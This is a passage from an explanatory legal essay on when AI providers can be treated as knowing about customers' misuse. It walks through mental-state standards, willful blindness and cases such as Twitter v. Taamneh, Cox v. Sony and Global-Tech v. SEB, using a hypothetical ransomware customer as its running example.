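# When AI providers are treated as knowing about misuse: willful blindness, red flags and the duty to look

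## What it means for a company to know about misuse

In US law, a company is seldom held responsible for a customer's crime merely because the customer used its product. What the company knew, or suspected and chose not to look into, usually matters. Lawyers call this the company's mental state, or *mens rea* (Latin for "guilty mind"). Banks and wholesalers have faced questions about their mental state for decades. Companies that sell artificial intelligence now face them too, because a customer can use the same model to draft a letter to a landlord or an extortion note, and the company running the model can often read both.

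Suppose a gang has a business account with a model provider, a company that develops an AI model and offers it to others. The gang uses the model to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The provider's automated filter flags the account nine times in a month. A reviewer opens one flag, reads a draft ransom note and writes "looks bad" in a ticket. Nobody in sales opens the ticket, and sales renews the contract. Now suppose instead that a manager had switched the filter off for large accounts a month earlier because its alerts kept delaying renewals, so there were no flags and no ticket. What did the company know in each case?

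In everyday speech, we can simply say that a company knew about misuse or took care not to know. A court has to be more exact, because different laws require different states of mind and a company has no mind of its own to examine.

### The ladder of mental states

American lawyers usually start from the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute, a law-reform body, produced in 1962 and that many states have adopted in whole or part. The Code boiled nearly eighty loosely defined terms down to five levels, as Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, a survey for the Congressional Research Service, recounts: purpose, knowledge, recklessness, negligence and strict liability. Willful blindness and reason to know, which come from court decisions and particular statutes, fit between them. In rough order of blame, with the ransomware account on every rung:

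| Mental state | What it means | The ransomware account |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the crime to happen | A manager tunes the model to write better ransomware, for a share of the takings |
| Actual knowledge | Awareness that a fact is true | The manager has read the ransom notes and renews the contract for the fee |
| Willful blindness | Believing a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation | The manager is nearly sure what the customer does, and tells reviewers not to open its logs |
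| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk | The manager sees a real chance that the customer is a gang, and renews without checking |
| Reason to know | Having information from which a reasonable person would have realised the truth | Victims' complaints sit on the manager's desk, and the manager fails to draw the obvious conclusion |
| Negligence | Failing to take reasonable care | No complaint reaches anyone, because the provider never set up an address for complaints |
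| Strict liability | No mental state required | The provider checked the customer carefully, found nothing, and still owes the penalty |

Under the Code, proof of a higher state satisfies a law that requires a lower one. The trouble is at the borders.

Justice Elena Kagan's plurality opinion in *Borden v. United States* (2021) uses two drivers to distinguish purpose from knowledge. One drives straight at a neighbor he hates because he wants to hit him. The other, a getaway driver, sees a pedestrian in his path and would much prefer a clear road, but drives on knowing he will run the pedestrian over. The getaway driver acts with knowledge but without purpose, as does a provider that would prefer honest customers but keeps a gang's account for the money, knowing the gang will misuse its service.

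Knowledge and recklessness differ in degree. Foster describes *United States v. Carr*, in which a man set fire to an apartment building and an occupant died. The trial judge reasoned that the mailboxes, gas meters and parked cars made it obvious that people lived there, and treated the man's indifference as equal to knowledge. The appeals court disagreed. Both require the defendant to actually perceive a risk, but knowledge of a result means perceiving it as practically certain, and the judge had made no finding on that.

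Willful blindness ranks above recklessness because every federal appeals circuit accepts that it can count as knowledge. The reckless manager in the table just doesn't check, while the willfully blind manager is already close to certain that misuse is happening and acts to stop anyone else from checking.

"Reason to know" is the least clear level of knowledge. In 2000 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit read "reasonable cause to believe", in a statute on drug-making chemicals, as something close to actual knowledge. In 2014 the same court read "reason to know", in a statute on false liens, as a two-part test of what information the defendant had and what a reasonable person would have inferred from it. Other circuits have read "reasonable cause to believe" in much the same two-part way. This reading is more useful for an AI provider because it starts with what was in the company's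 files. In a negligence claim, a plaintiff can go further and argue that the company should have had more information in those files.

The phrase "knew or should have known", which appears in legal complaints, conflates actual knowledge with negligence. In *United States v. Ladish Malting Co.* (1998), a workplace-death prosecution, the trial judge let the jury convict on roughly that basis even though the statute required willfulness. The appeals court held that this was an error and warned that this approach would merge four separate mental states into one.

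### Whose mind counts

Under federal criminal law, Foster explains, courts attribute an employee's knowledge or other mental state to the company if the employee committed the offense within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even when company policy forbade the conduct. The *Model Penal Code* is narrower for most crimes and focuses on the board and senior managers.

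Neither rule fits the ransomware account neatly. The reviewer had read the ransom note, but the salesperson who renewed the contract had not. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court added up what different employees knew and treated the total as the bank's own knowledge. Other courts have doubted this approach, particularly where the law requires something more than knowledge. It is therefore unclear whether a provider can protect itself by keeping its safety staff and sales staff apart.

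And if only the filter saw anything? Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes that courts treat a company's search and detection systems as part of what it knows, and offers a score for how available a fact was:

score = 1 / (1 + T/τ) × (1 − ε)

Here T is the expected time (or other resources) needed to establish the fact, τ is a reference time suited to the context, and ε is the procedure's overall error rate. With a reference time of one hour, a one-minute search with a 5% error rate scores 0.93, while thirty days of continuous reading with the same error rate scores about 0.001. Under Perrier's scheme, a company that ran a high-scoring search has actual knowledge of the result, and one that could have run it but didn't has constructive knowledge (another name for reason to know). Deliberately suppressing an easy and accurate test would be evidence of willful blindness,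 which fairly describes the manager who switched off the filter.

This is one author's proposal, not the law, and it still requires a hard judgment about where to set τ and the threshold score. In practice, even a filter with a low error rate can produce mostly false flags when misuse is rare. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a gang, and that the filter misjudges 1% of honest accounts and 1% of criminal ones. It will flag about 100 honest accounts for every gang it catches. A single unread flag is therefore weak evidence that the company knew anything about that customer. Nine flags are stronger evidence, and a reviewer having read the ransom note is much stronger still.

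### Knowing that it happens, and knowing who is doing it

Any provider with millions of users knows that some of them are criminals, but this is only general knowledge. Specific knowledge means knowing that a particular account belongs to a criminal. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorists' use of social media, the Supreme Court declined to treat general knowledge as enough for aiding and abetting. It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", as quoted in *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for practising lawyers.

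Even fairly specific knowledge may not support a criminal case. In 2014 federal prosecutors charged the delivery company FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. They alleged that officials had warned it repeatedly, and that it went on shipping after learning of pharmacy owners' arrests and convictions. FedEx pleaded not guilty. The judge asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who had dealt regularly with the company and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy, and four days into the trial the prosecutors dropped the case. Just Security takes this as a sign that knowledge plus indifference generally falls short of criminal aiding and abetting. That's probably right as a prediction, but the prosecutors gave no reasons, so the dismissal settles nothing. (FedEx's rival UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.)

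Even if a company knows only that some of its customers will be criminals, that general knowledge can support a claim that the company was careless. A regulator can also require such a company to run a monitoring program.

Knowing that a model could be misused is different from knowing that someone is misusing it. Suppose a provider's pre-release tests show that its model can write working ransomware. The test report proves that the provider knew of a hazard, and *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that manufacturers' internal risk assessments routinely serve as evidence of such knowledge in product liability cases. But the report doesn't show that anyone is using the model to write ransomware. It is relevant to whether releasing the model was reckless or its design was defective, and much less relevant to whether the provider helped a ransomware gang. Indiana prosecutors made a similar argument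 about a known hazard when they charged Ford with reckless homicide over a fatal fuel-tank fire in a Pinto, and the jury acquitted the company.

*Operational Agency* also goes much further, arguing that training a model is a form of research and that courts should treat developers as knowing the risks reflected in the training data. That seems too strong. Training data often includes much of the public internet, so developers would "know" of nearly every risk anyone has written about, and knowledge would no longer distinguish careful developers from careless ones. The modest version, that a manager who has read the test report has less excuse for misreading the flags, is more persuasive.

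### A crime, a civil suit and a regulator's penalty

The same events can put a company in front of a prosecutor, a private plaintiff and a regulator, who have to prove different things.

A prosecutor must prove every element of a crime, including the mental state, beyond a reasonable doubt. Knowledge alone is normally not enough to convict someone of helping with another person's crime, because aiding and abetting in federal law requires an intention to bring the crime about. Florida is testing how far its own version of the doctrine reaches. In April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, bears responsibility for a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026),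 relies on a state law that makes anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as guilty as the person who commits it. Prosecutors subpoenaed the company's policies on users' threats and on reporting crime to the police. OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman said the chatbot had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged harm (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). In September Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*), which may suggest some doubt that the existing law is sufficient.

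In a civil suit, the plaintiff usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"), and for many claims negligence is enough. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that Uthmeier sued OpenAI in June 2026, so Florida is now using both routes. *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that survivors of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have also sued, alleging that OpenAI knew of the attacker's plan and chose not to warn the authorities. OpenAI has said that the attacker's account did not meet its threshold for referral to police.

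A federal agency that seeks a penalty in its own formal hearing must generally meet the civil burden of proof too, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The regulator's main advantage tends to be that many penalty provisions require only reason to know, or no mental state at all. Regulators can also demand documents long before they accuse anyone. ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) reported that in June 2026 several states sent OpenAI a subpoena about user safety.

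### Who stands where, and what each can see

So far the provider has been a single company that trains the model, runs it and deals with the customer. Often several companies share that work, and one company may play more than one of these parts:

- The developer that trains a model sees the training data and the test results, but little of the people who use the model on someone else's system.
- The operator of an app sees accounts, payments and conversations, within whatever privacy limits apply.
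- A business that builds the model into its own product sees its own customers and what they type, while the model provider behind it typically receives the text without the customer's name.
- A cloud host, which rents out the computing power on which others train or run models, sees who pays and how much computing they use, but normally not the content of the work.
- A publisher of open weights, the numerical settings that let anyone run a model on their own machines, sees downloads and nothing that happens afterwards.

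Neumann and Singh (2026) observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party can generally see and control only the part of a system it manages. Open weights don't solve this, because the software built around an open model can be as opaque as any other. If a ransomware gang buys access through a small software firm, the model provider may see one busy account under a respectable name. Much of the ignorance in this industry is honest, which makes deliberate ignorance harder to spot.

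### Why banks, exporters and drug suppliers

The closest precedents for AI companies are the rules for banks, exporters and drug suppliers, which have had to separate companies that didn't know about misuse from those that deliberately avoided finding out. These older industries sell mostly lawful products and services to many customers, a few of whom use them to do grave harm. A bank can't refuse to move money because some people launder it, and a wholesaler can't stop selling painkillers because some pharmacies feed addiction, so regulators told these businesses how to look for misuse. Banks must carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks on who a customer is and who owns it. Exporters must resolve red flags, meaning signs of possible misuse, before they ship. Drug suppliers must catch suspicious orders.

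The comparison with a wholesaler is imperfect in at least three ways. AI providers handle far more exchanges than a wholesaler handles orders, much of what they would have to inspect is private conversation, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can copy them without going back to the provider.

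## How to find out which mental state the law requires

Whether a provider knew enough depends on the claim against it, so a review of any misuse case should start with the wording of that claim. In the ransomware example, suppose the manager was nearly sure what the customer was doing and told reviewers not to open the account's logs. A prosecutor who charges the provider with helping the gang extort its victims must prove that someone at the company meant the extortion to succeed. If the offense requires only knowledge of what the customer was doing, a court can treat the manager's avoidance as knowledge, and the prosecutor may win on the same facts. A victim who sues for negligence does not have to prove intent or knowledge.

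Willful blindness usually can't substitute for intent, because it shows little about what the manager wanted. He may have wanted the gang to succeed, or he may just have wanted the renewal to go through before the end of the quarter.

The parts of a single claim can also require different mental states. In patent law, a company that "actively induces" someone else's infringement is liable for it, and in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) the Supreme Court held that the company must know that the acts it encourages infringe a patent. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) explains that the Court held that willful blindness satisfies this knowledge requirement, but recklessness and negligence do not. The patent owner must still prove the active inducement. It therefore helps to list each part of a claim with the mental state it requires.

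### When knowledge is not enough

Even a statute that says "knowingly" may leave unclear which mental state it requires. In 2017 an attacker acting for ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that covers anyone who aids and abets international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that ISIS used the platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies knew this but removed too little of the group's content.

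The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. According to the official summary in Justia's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the justices accepted that the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's enterprise, but held that they had not knowingly and substantially helped with the attack itself. Courts weigh the help and the knowledge together, so a plaintiff with little evidence of one needs more of the other. The companies had treated ISIS much like any other user, and their recommendation algorithms had matched its videos to viewers as they did all other content. The family mostly complained that the companies had failed to act, but it identified no duty to cut off customers who used the service for crime. The Court added that even if such a duty existed, breaching it through such distant inaction would not have amounted to aiding and abetting.

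A smaller part of the case may matter more to AI companies. The family alleged that Google had reviewed and approved ISIS videos for a program that shared advertising revenue with the people who posted them. The justices rejected this claim too, but largely because the complaint didn't state the amounts, the number of accounts or the content of the videos. A plaintiff who could show that a provider's staff had vetted a particular criminal's paid account would have a stronger claim, though not necessarily a winning one.

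Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar theory. Mexico had sued seven American gun makers in 2021. A federal statute bars most suits over criminals' misuse of guns, but not those against companies that knowingly violated a gun law, and helping a dealer make an illegal sale can count as a violation. Mexico alleged that the makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to cartel traffickers, declined to police those dealers, and designed some guns to appeal to cartels. Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, held that the alleged conduct did not amount to aiding and abetting.

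Her opinion is the most usable guide to the doctrine. An aider must take a positive step and must intend to help the crime succeed. The aider must normally help with a specific crime, and a plaintiff who alleges help with a whole category of crimes must show that the help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Failing to act rarely counts unless a separate law required action, and ordinary business that occasionally helps a criminal rarely counts either.

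Mexico's complaint fell short on almost all of this. It named no rogue dealers, and the makers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers. The Court found it plausible that the makers knew some dealers were breaking the law and could have done more to find out which, but it called this indifference. It probably wasn't willful blindness either, despite Mexico's accusation that the makers took a "see-no-evil, hear-no-evil, speak-no-evil approach" to distribution, because the makers had only general knowledge that some dealers were breaking the law.

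Kagan went further, doubting that selling to known lawbreakers on the same terms offered to everyone else could ever count as aiding and abetting "without more". Providers' lawyers will quote this passage. In *Direct Sales* (1943), the mail-order pharmacy that lost on such a charge had used discounts and pressure to increase a doctor's morphine orders.

### The notices in Cox v. Sony

In the gun case, the makers arguably didn't know which dealers were the problem. By contrast, Cox Communications, an internet service provider with about six million subscribers, had notices identifying the connections used to share songs illegally. MarkMonitor, a firm tracing the sharing for Sony and other music companies, sent Cox 163,148 notices in roughly two years, each giving a subscriber's internet address.

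The Supreme Court's opinion of March 25, 2026, which FindLaw reproduces, describes how Cox said it responded to infringement notices. Cox sent the subscriber a warning after the second notice. After further notices, it cut off access until the subscriber replied, and then suspended service until the subscriber called and heard a warning by phone. After 13 notices, the subscriber faced termination. Cox terminated 32 subscribers for infringement in the period. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills, and that Cox employees had said they preferred keeping the revenue to acting on notices. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified.

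A jury found the infringement willful and awarded $1 billion. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ordered a new assessment of damages but upheld Cox's contributory liability (liability for contributing to someone else's infringement), because it considered supplying a product while knowing that the customer will use it to infringe culpable enough. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it, or that it sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had done neither, and knowing about infringement while doing too little about it was not enough to make it liable. Ochoa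 notes that appeals courts had accepted knowledge plus a material contribution as a basis for liability for over fifty years, and the majority seems to have discarded that standard.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as another route to liability. She pointed out that under the common law, a court can infer intent from knowledge when someone acts while certain, or substantially certain, of the result. A person who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody can be liable without wanting anyone shot.

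Under her approach, Cox was not liable because it didn't know whom it was accused of helping. A notice identified a connection but not the person using it. In a family home, the infringer might have been a teenager or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password, and some of Cox's customers were hospitals, universities and smaller internet providers with thousands of users.

A model provider often knows more than that. It may have one customer's login, a payment record and the text of a ransom note that a reviewer has read. Under Sotomayor's reasoning, a court could infer that a provider that keeps serving the account intends the extortion, at least if the provider is substantially certain that it will continue. Thomas's reasoning, if it applies outside copyright at all, would protect the provider.

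### How far a copyright ruling reaches

There are good reasons to limit *Cox* to copyright. The Copyright Act has no express rule on liability for other people's infringement, and the majority was reluctant to expand a form of liability that judges had created. Congress has written rules on liability for other people's wrongdoing into other statutes, including the terrorism statute in *Taamneh* and the general criminal statute on aiding and abetting, and courts must apply the words of each. The Court also left vicarious copyright liability unchanged. A company can be vicariously liable for infringement it doesn't know about if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringement and profits directly from it.

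Thomas, however, drew his main principle from a 1911 case about an unlicensed film of *Ben-Hur*. The Court there relied on the general idea that, for a seller of ordinary goods, knowing that a buyer plans something unlawful and being indifferent to it does not make the seller responsible. That idea is easy to apply outside copyright, and Ochoa predicts that defendants in trademark cases will try to use *Cox*. Within copyright, Mondaq's *What the Supreme Court Ruling in Cox v. Sony Means* suggests that the decision may close off aiding-and-abetting claims altogether. An AI provider facing a claim over fraud or violence would do best to treat *Cox* as persuasive support and to plan on the basis of *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, which interpret aiding and abetting directly.

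Lower mental states still matter even in copyright law. A 1998 statute gives companies that store users' material a safe harbor, which they lose if they become aware of facts that make an infringement apparent and don't remove the material quickly. Lawyers call this awareness red-flag knowledge. Courts require awareness of specific infringements, because the statute doesn't require hosts to monitor their services. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), the Second Circuit appeals court also allowed copyright owners to prove that awareness through willful blindness. Losing the safe harbor only removes a defense, however. After *Cox*, the copyright owner must still prove inducement or a tailored service to win on contributory liability.

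### What purpose looks like

Companies sometimes go beyond tolerating crime and promote it. Backpage.com was a classified-advertising site that the Justice Department called the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads. In 2018 the department seized the site and indicted seven people under the Travel Act and other laws. The Travel Act requires an intent to promote or facilitate unlawful activity.

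Prosecutors relied on the conduct of Backpage's staff to prove intent, according to Just Security. The indictment alleged that employees removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements before publishing them, coached advertisers on rewording ads to get past the site's own rules, and capped the number of alerts Backpage sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation. It also alleged that Backpage sought to win Craigslist's business after that rival site closed its adult section. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified. A jury convicted three other executives in 2023, but found one of them, co-founder Michael Lacey, guilty on only a single money-laundering count.

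Deliberate ignorance can matter even where the law requires intent, as the cap on alerts shows. A jury that has already heard about the editing and the coaching can reasonably treat the cap as further evidence of what the company was trying to protect, even though the cap alone would not prove that the company wanted the crimes to happen.

Comparing Backpage with the abandoned prosecution of FedEx, Just Security picks out three factors that help a judge or jury to infer purpose:

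- How specific the help was. Backpage's staff worked on individual advertisements and kept lists of code words. The equivalent at a model provider would be an account manager who advises a customer on rephrasing requests for ransom notes so that the filter lets them through.
- Whom the help served. Advice on disguising an offer of prostitution is useful only to people selling it, whereas a company that gives criminals the same service as everyone else is much harder to convict.
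- How the company shaped its business. Prosecutors would look for a product designed or marketed to win criminal customers, such as a model advertised on a hacking forum for its lack of safeguards.

Two cases are a weak basis for a test, but the factors fit the Supreme Court's decisions. A provider's legal team can also look for these factors in the company's own emails and product plans.

AI makes it harder to judge how specific a company's help was. Backpage needed employees to edit the ads, but a model can write a detailed, tailored ransom note without any employee taking part. It is uncertain whether a court would count that text as help from the company. In *Taamneh*, the justices regarded the recommendation algorithms as neutral infrastructure, which favors the provider. But drafting a ransom note is much closer to the crime than showing a video to someone likely to watch it.

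### The neutral-tools policy and the Tornado Cash case

Prosecutors choose which cases to bring, so their policies matter as well as the courts' rules. Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, told the cryptocurrency industry in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime" and that developers of neutral tools should not generally answer for other people's misuse (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*). He stressed that aiding and abetting and conspiracy both require specific intent. He added that the law is technology neutral and that prosecutors would consider everything a developer did and every service it provided.

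AI companies can take only limited comfort from this. The speech was about digital assets, it doesn't bind any court, and a later administration could take a different view of conduct still within the limitation period, which is normally five years for federal crimes.

The prosecution of Roman Storm shows that this comfort is limited. Storm helped create Tornado Cash, a service that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders can't easily trace it. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* reports that jurors could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions.

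Storm was convicted on a count that depended on knowledge. Prosecutors had dropped an allegation that he failed to register the business, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case*. They kept the part of the statute that covers moving funds "known to the defendant" to come from crime, or funds that someone intends to use to support it. The verdict doesn't show that the jurors thought Storm knew about the criminals but didn't mean to help them, because money laundering also depends heavily on knowledge and juries don't give reasons.

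Galeotti said in his speech that the department would not approve new charges under this provision against a third party where the software is truly decentralized, only automates transactions between users, and gives the third party no control of users' assets. Prosecutors still defended Storm's conviction in a 113-page brief, covered by DL News' *Prosecutors continue to pursue Roman Storm despite DOJ guidance*. Storm's lawyers later cited *Cox* in his favor. The government replied that the ruling was "inapposite" and that Storm and Tornado Cash had taken no meaningful steps to curb illicit use, according to The Block's *DOJ rejects Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm's latest bid to dismiss charges* (2026). If courts accept that distinction, a provider's record of warnings and suspensions will help it even where no law requires them.

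The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that on August 25, 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla moved the retrial on the laundering and sanctions charges to April 26, 2027. Storm's motion for acquittal was still undecided. The conviction carries a maximum of five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a campaign group that supports Storm.

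### Claims about the company's own conduct

A prosecutor who can't prove that a provider meant to help a criminal may focus instead on the provider's own conduct, for which recklessness is sometimes enough. Just Security illustrates this with *People v. Knoller* (2007). Marjorie Knoller kept two large, aggressive dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. Despite repeated warnings and about thirty incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs, she kept walking them unmuzzled, and they killed a neighbor. The California Supreme Court held that second-degree murder in such a case requires awareness of endangering another person's life, but not a wish to kill or even a belief that death is highly probable.

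A provider that received repeated, credible warnings about a specific and imminent danger and refused to adopt an obvious safeguard would look somewhat like Knoller. But prosecutors have seldom brought such a case against a technology company. When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television program. Just Security rates the present criminal risk for AI developers as low, but expects it to rise as companies learn more about the dangers.

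### Should the law always require intent?

Some lawyers and judges want to apply the approach in *Cox* more widely to general-purpose services. Their best argument is that a knowledge rule would catch too many businesses. A phone company, for example, knows that drug dealers use its network. In *Taamneh* the Court feared that without a demanding standard "ordinary merchants could become liable for any misuse of their goods" (quoted in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*).

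Innocent customers would suffer as well. If each notice exposed Cox to damages, its cheapest response would be to disconnect anyone accused, including a hospital with one infringing visitor. An AI provider whose filter flags a hundred honest accounts for every one run by a gang would have the same incentive. A knowledge rule can also make it risky for a company to look for misuse, because every log a reviewer opens may become evidence against it. Legislators can always impose particular duties where they want them. Justice Jackson made a related point in her separate opinion in *Smith & Wesson*, writing that Congress had left gun makers open to liability only for breaching duties that legislatures, rather than courts, had created.

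Opponents of an intent-only rule reply that it does not cover a company that knows about misuse and does nothing. A manager who has read a gang's ransom notes and renews its account for the fee, giving it the same service as any other customer, has neither encouraged extortion nor tailored a product to it. Sotomayor objected that after *Cox* an internet provider can sell a connection to every infringer who wants one "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement". Cox's lawyer conceded at oral argument that the safe harbor would no longer do anything under such a rule. An intent-only rule also makes it safe for a company to look for misuse without giving it a reason to. Managers are equally protected whether or not they read the logs, so it is cheaper not to pay for reviewers.

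The intent rule seems right for a company like Cox, which couldn't see what its customers were sending or which person was sending it. It is much harder to defend for a provider that sees a particular customer's criminal plans. For now, though, informed indifference matters mostly in claims that don't require intent, including negligence suits and regulators' penalties.

| Type of claim | Mental state required | Does willful blindness suffice? |
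|---|---|---|
| Federal crime of aiding and abetting | Intent to help the crime succeed, plus a positive act | Usually not, though it can be evidence of intent |
| Criminal conspiracy | Knowingly joining an agreement, with intent that the crime be carried out | Usually not |
| Travel Act, as in Backpage | Intent to promote or facilitate unlawful activity | Not alone |
| Civil aiding and abetting of terrorism | Knowing and substantial help that amounts to culpable participation | It may supply the knowledge, but not the participation |
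| Contributory copyright infringement | Intent, proved by inducement or a tailored service | No |
| Inducing patent infringement | Active inducement, with knowledge that the acts infringe | Yes, for the knowledge |
| Loss of a host's copyright safe harbor | Actual or red-flag knowledge of a specific infringement, without prompt removal | Yes, if it concerns specific infringements |
| Transmitting criminal funds, as in the Storm case | Knowledge that the funds come from crime, or that someone intends them to support it | Generally yes, for the knowledge; a conspiracy charge also requires an agreement |
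| Crimes of recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustified risk | Yes, where it concerns that risk |
| Negligence suit | None; failure to take reasonable care | Not needed |
| Regulator's penalty | Varies: often reason to know, sometimes none | Often more than the regulator needs |

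## How to test for willful blindness

When a law requires knowledge, proof of willful blindness is usually enough. Courts took more than a century to settle on a test for it, and they still disagree about whether simply not asking counts as avoiding the truth.

### The cases behind the test

In the winter of 1892–93, Spurr, the president of a Nashville bank, certified four checks, worth $95,641.95 in all, for a firm of cotton traders whose account was overdrawn. Certifying a check meant promising that the money was there, and a federal statute made it a crime to do this willfully when it wasn't. Spurr said he had asked the cashier or the exchange clerk every time and been told the account was good. There was also evidence that the cashier had misled him and the bank's directors.

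In *Spurr v. United States* (1899), the Supreme Court wrote that jurors may presume a wrongful purpose if a bank officer who certifies a check "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of whether the customer has the money to cover it. Later courts cite the case for that line, but the Court ordered a new trial for Spurr. When the jurors asked about the law, the trial judge had read them the section that made it unlawful to certify checks the customer couldn't cover, but left out the one that made only willful violations a crime. The Supreme Court held that Spurr was entitled to the full benefit of his defense that he had asked the proper people and believed their answers.

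The modern doctrine comes more from a drug case. In a Tijuana bar, a stranger offered to sell marijuana to a man named Jewell, then offered him $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. Jewell's friend thought it didn't sound right and refused. Jewell looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed an odd empty space, but he didn't look further. Officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat. According to a drug agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car, but had assumed that if he couldn't find it, the people at the border wouldn't either.

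In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), nine of thirteen judges of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld Jewell's drug conviction. The trial judge had told the jurors that they could convict him even if he was not actually aware of the drugs, provided that his ignorance was entirely the result of "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The nine appeals judges reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that in ordinary speech people "know" things they are less than certain about. They also expected drug traffickers to take full advantage of a deliberate-ignorance defense if the court allowed one.

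The majority relied on section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, under which a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. The section doesn't require any act of avoidance. Its drafters limited it to existing facts and excluded the future results of a person's conduct. For an AI provider, the rule can therefore apply to whether a current customer is an extortion gang, but not to whether a new model will help some future customer write ransomware.

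Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge, and three colleagues dissented, raising three objections to the jury instruction in Jewell's case. First, it didn't mention high probability. A child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico may decide to take it home without looking inside, and he is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs. Second, the instruction didn't tell jurors to acquit Jewell if he actually believed the car contained no drugs, so they might have convicted him because a reasonable man would have searched it better. Third, it let jurors convict a man they considered truly ignorant, even though the statute required knowledge.

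The majority conceded that the first two points belonged in the instruction, but thought its wording implied them. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both. It also forbids jurors to find knowledge if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

The Supreme Court, which Kennedy had since joined, adopted its own test in a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply fryers to the American company Sunbeam. In Hong Kong, it bought a fryer made by the French company SEB, which carried no US patent markings because it was sold there, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling its fryers.

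Eight justices ruled against Pentalpha in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Justice Samuel Alito's opinion drew two requirements from the appeals courts' decisions:

1. The defendant must personally believe that a fact is highly probable.
2. The defendant must "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact".

Together, these two requirements set a higher standard than recklessness, which requires only awareness of a substantial risk, and negligence, which requires no awareness at all. The lower court had blurred these distinctions by accepting a "known risk" in place of a high probability, and "deliberate indifference" in place of active efforts to stay ignorant.

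Pentalpha lost even under the stricter test. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on numerous US patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually lack US patent markings. The justices could think of no reason why he had withheld information from the lawyer, except to be able to deny knowledge later.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, the Court had never before held that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and the ruling could extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that the Court appeared to be extending it to all those crimes without having heard from criminal defense lawyers.

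### Proving what someone believed

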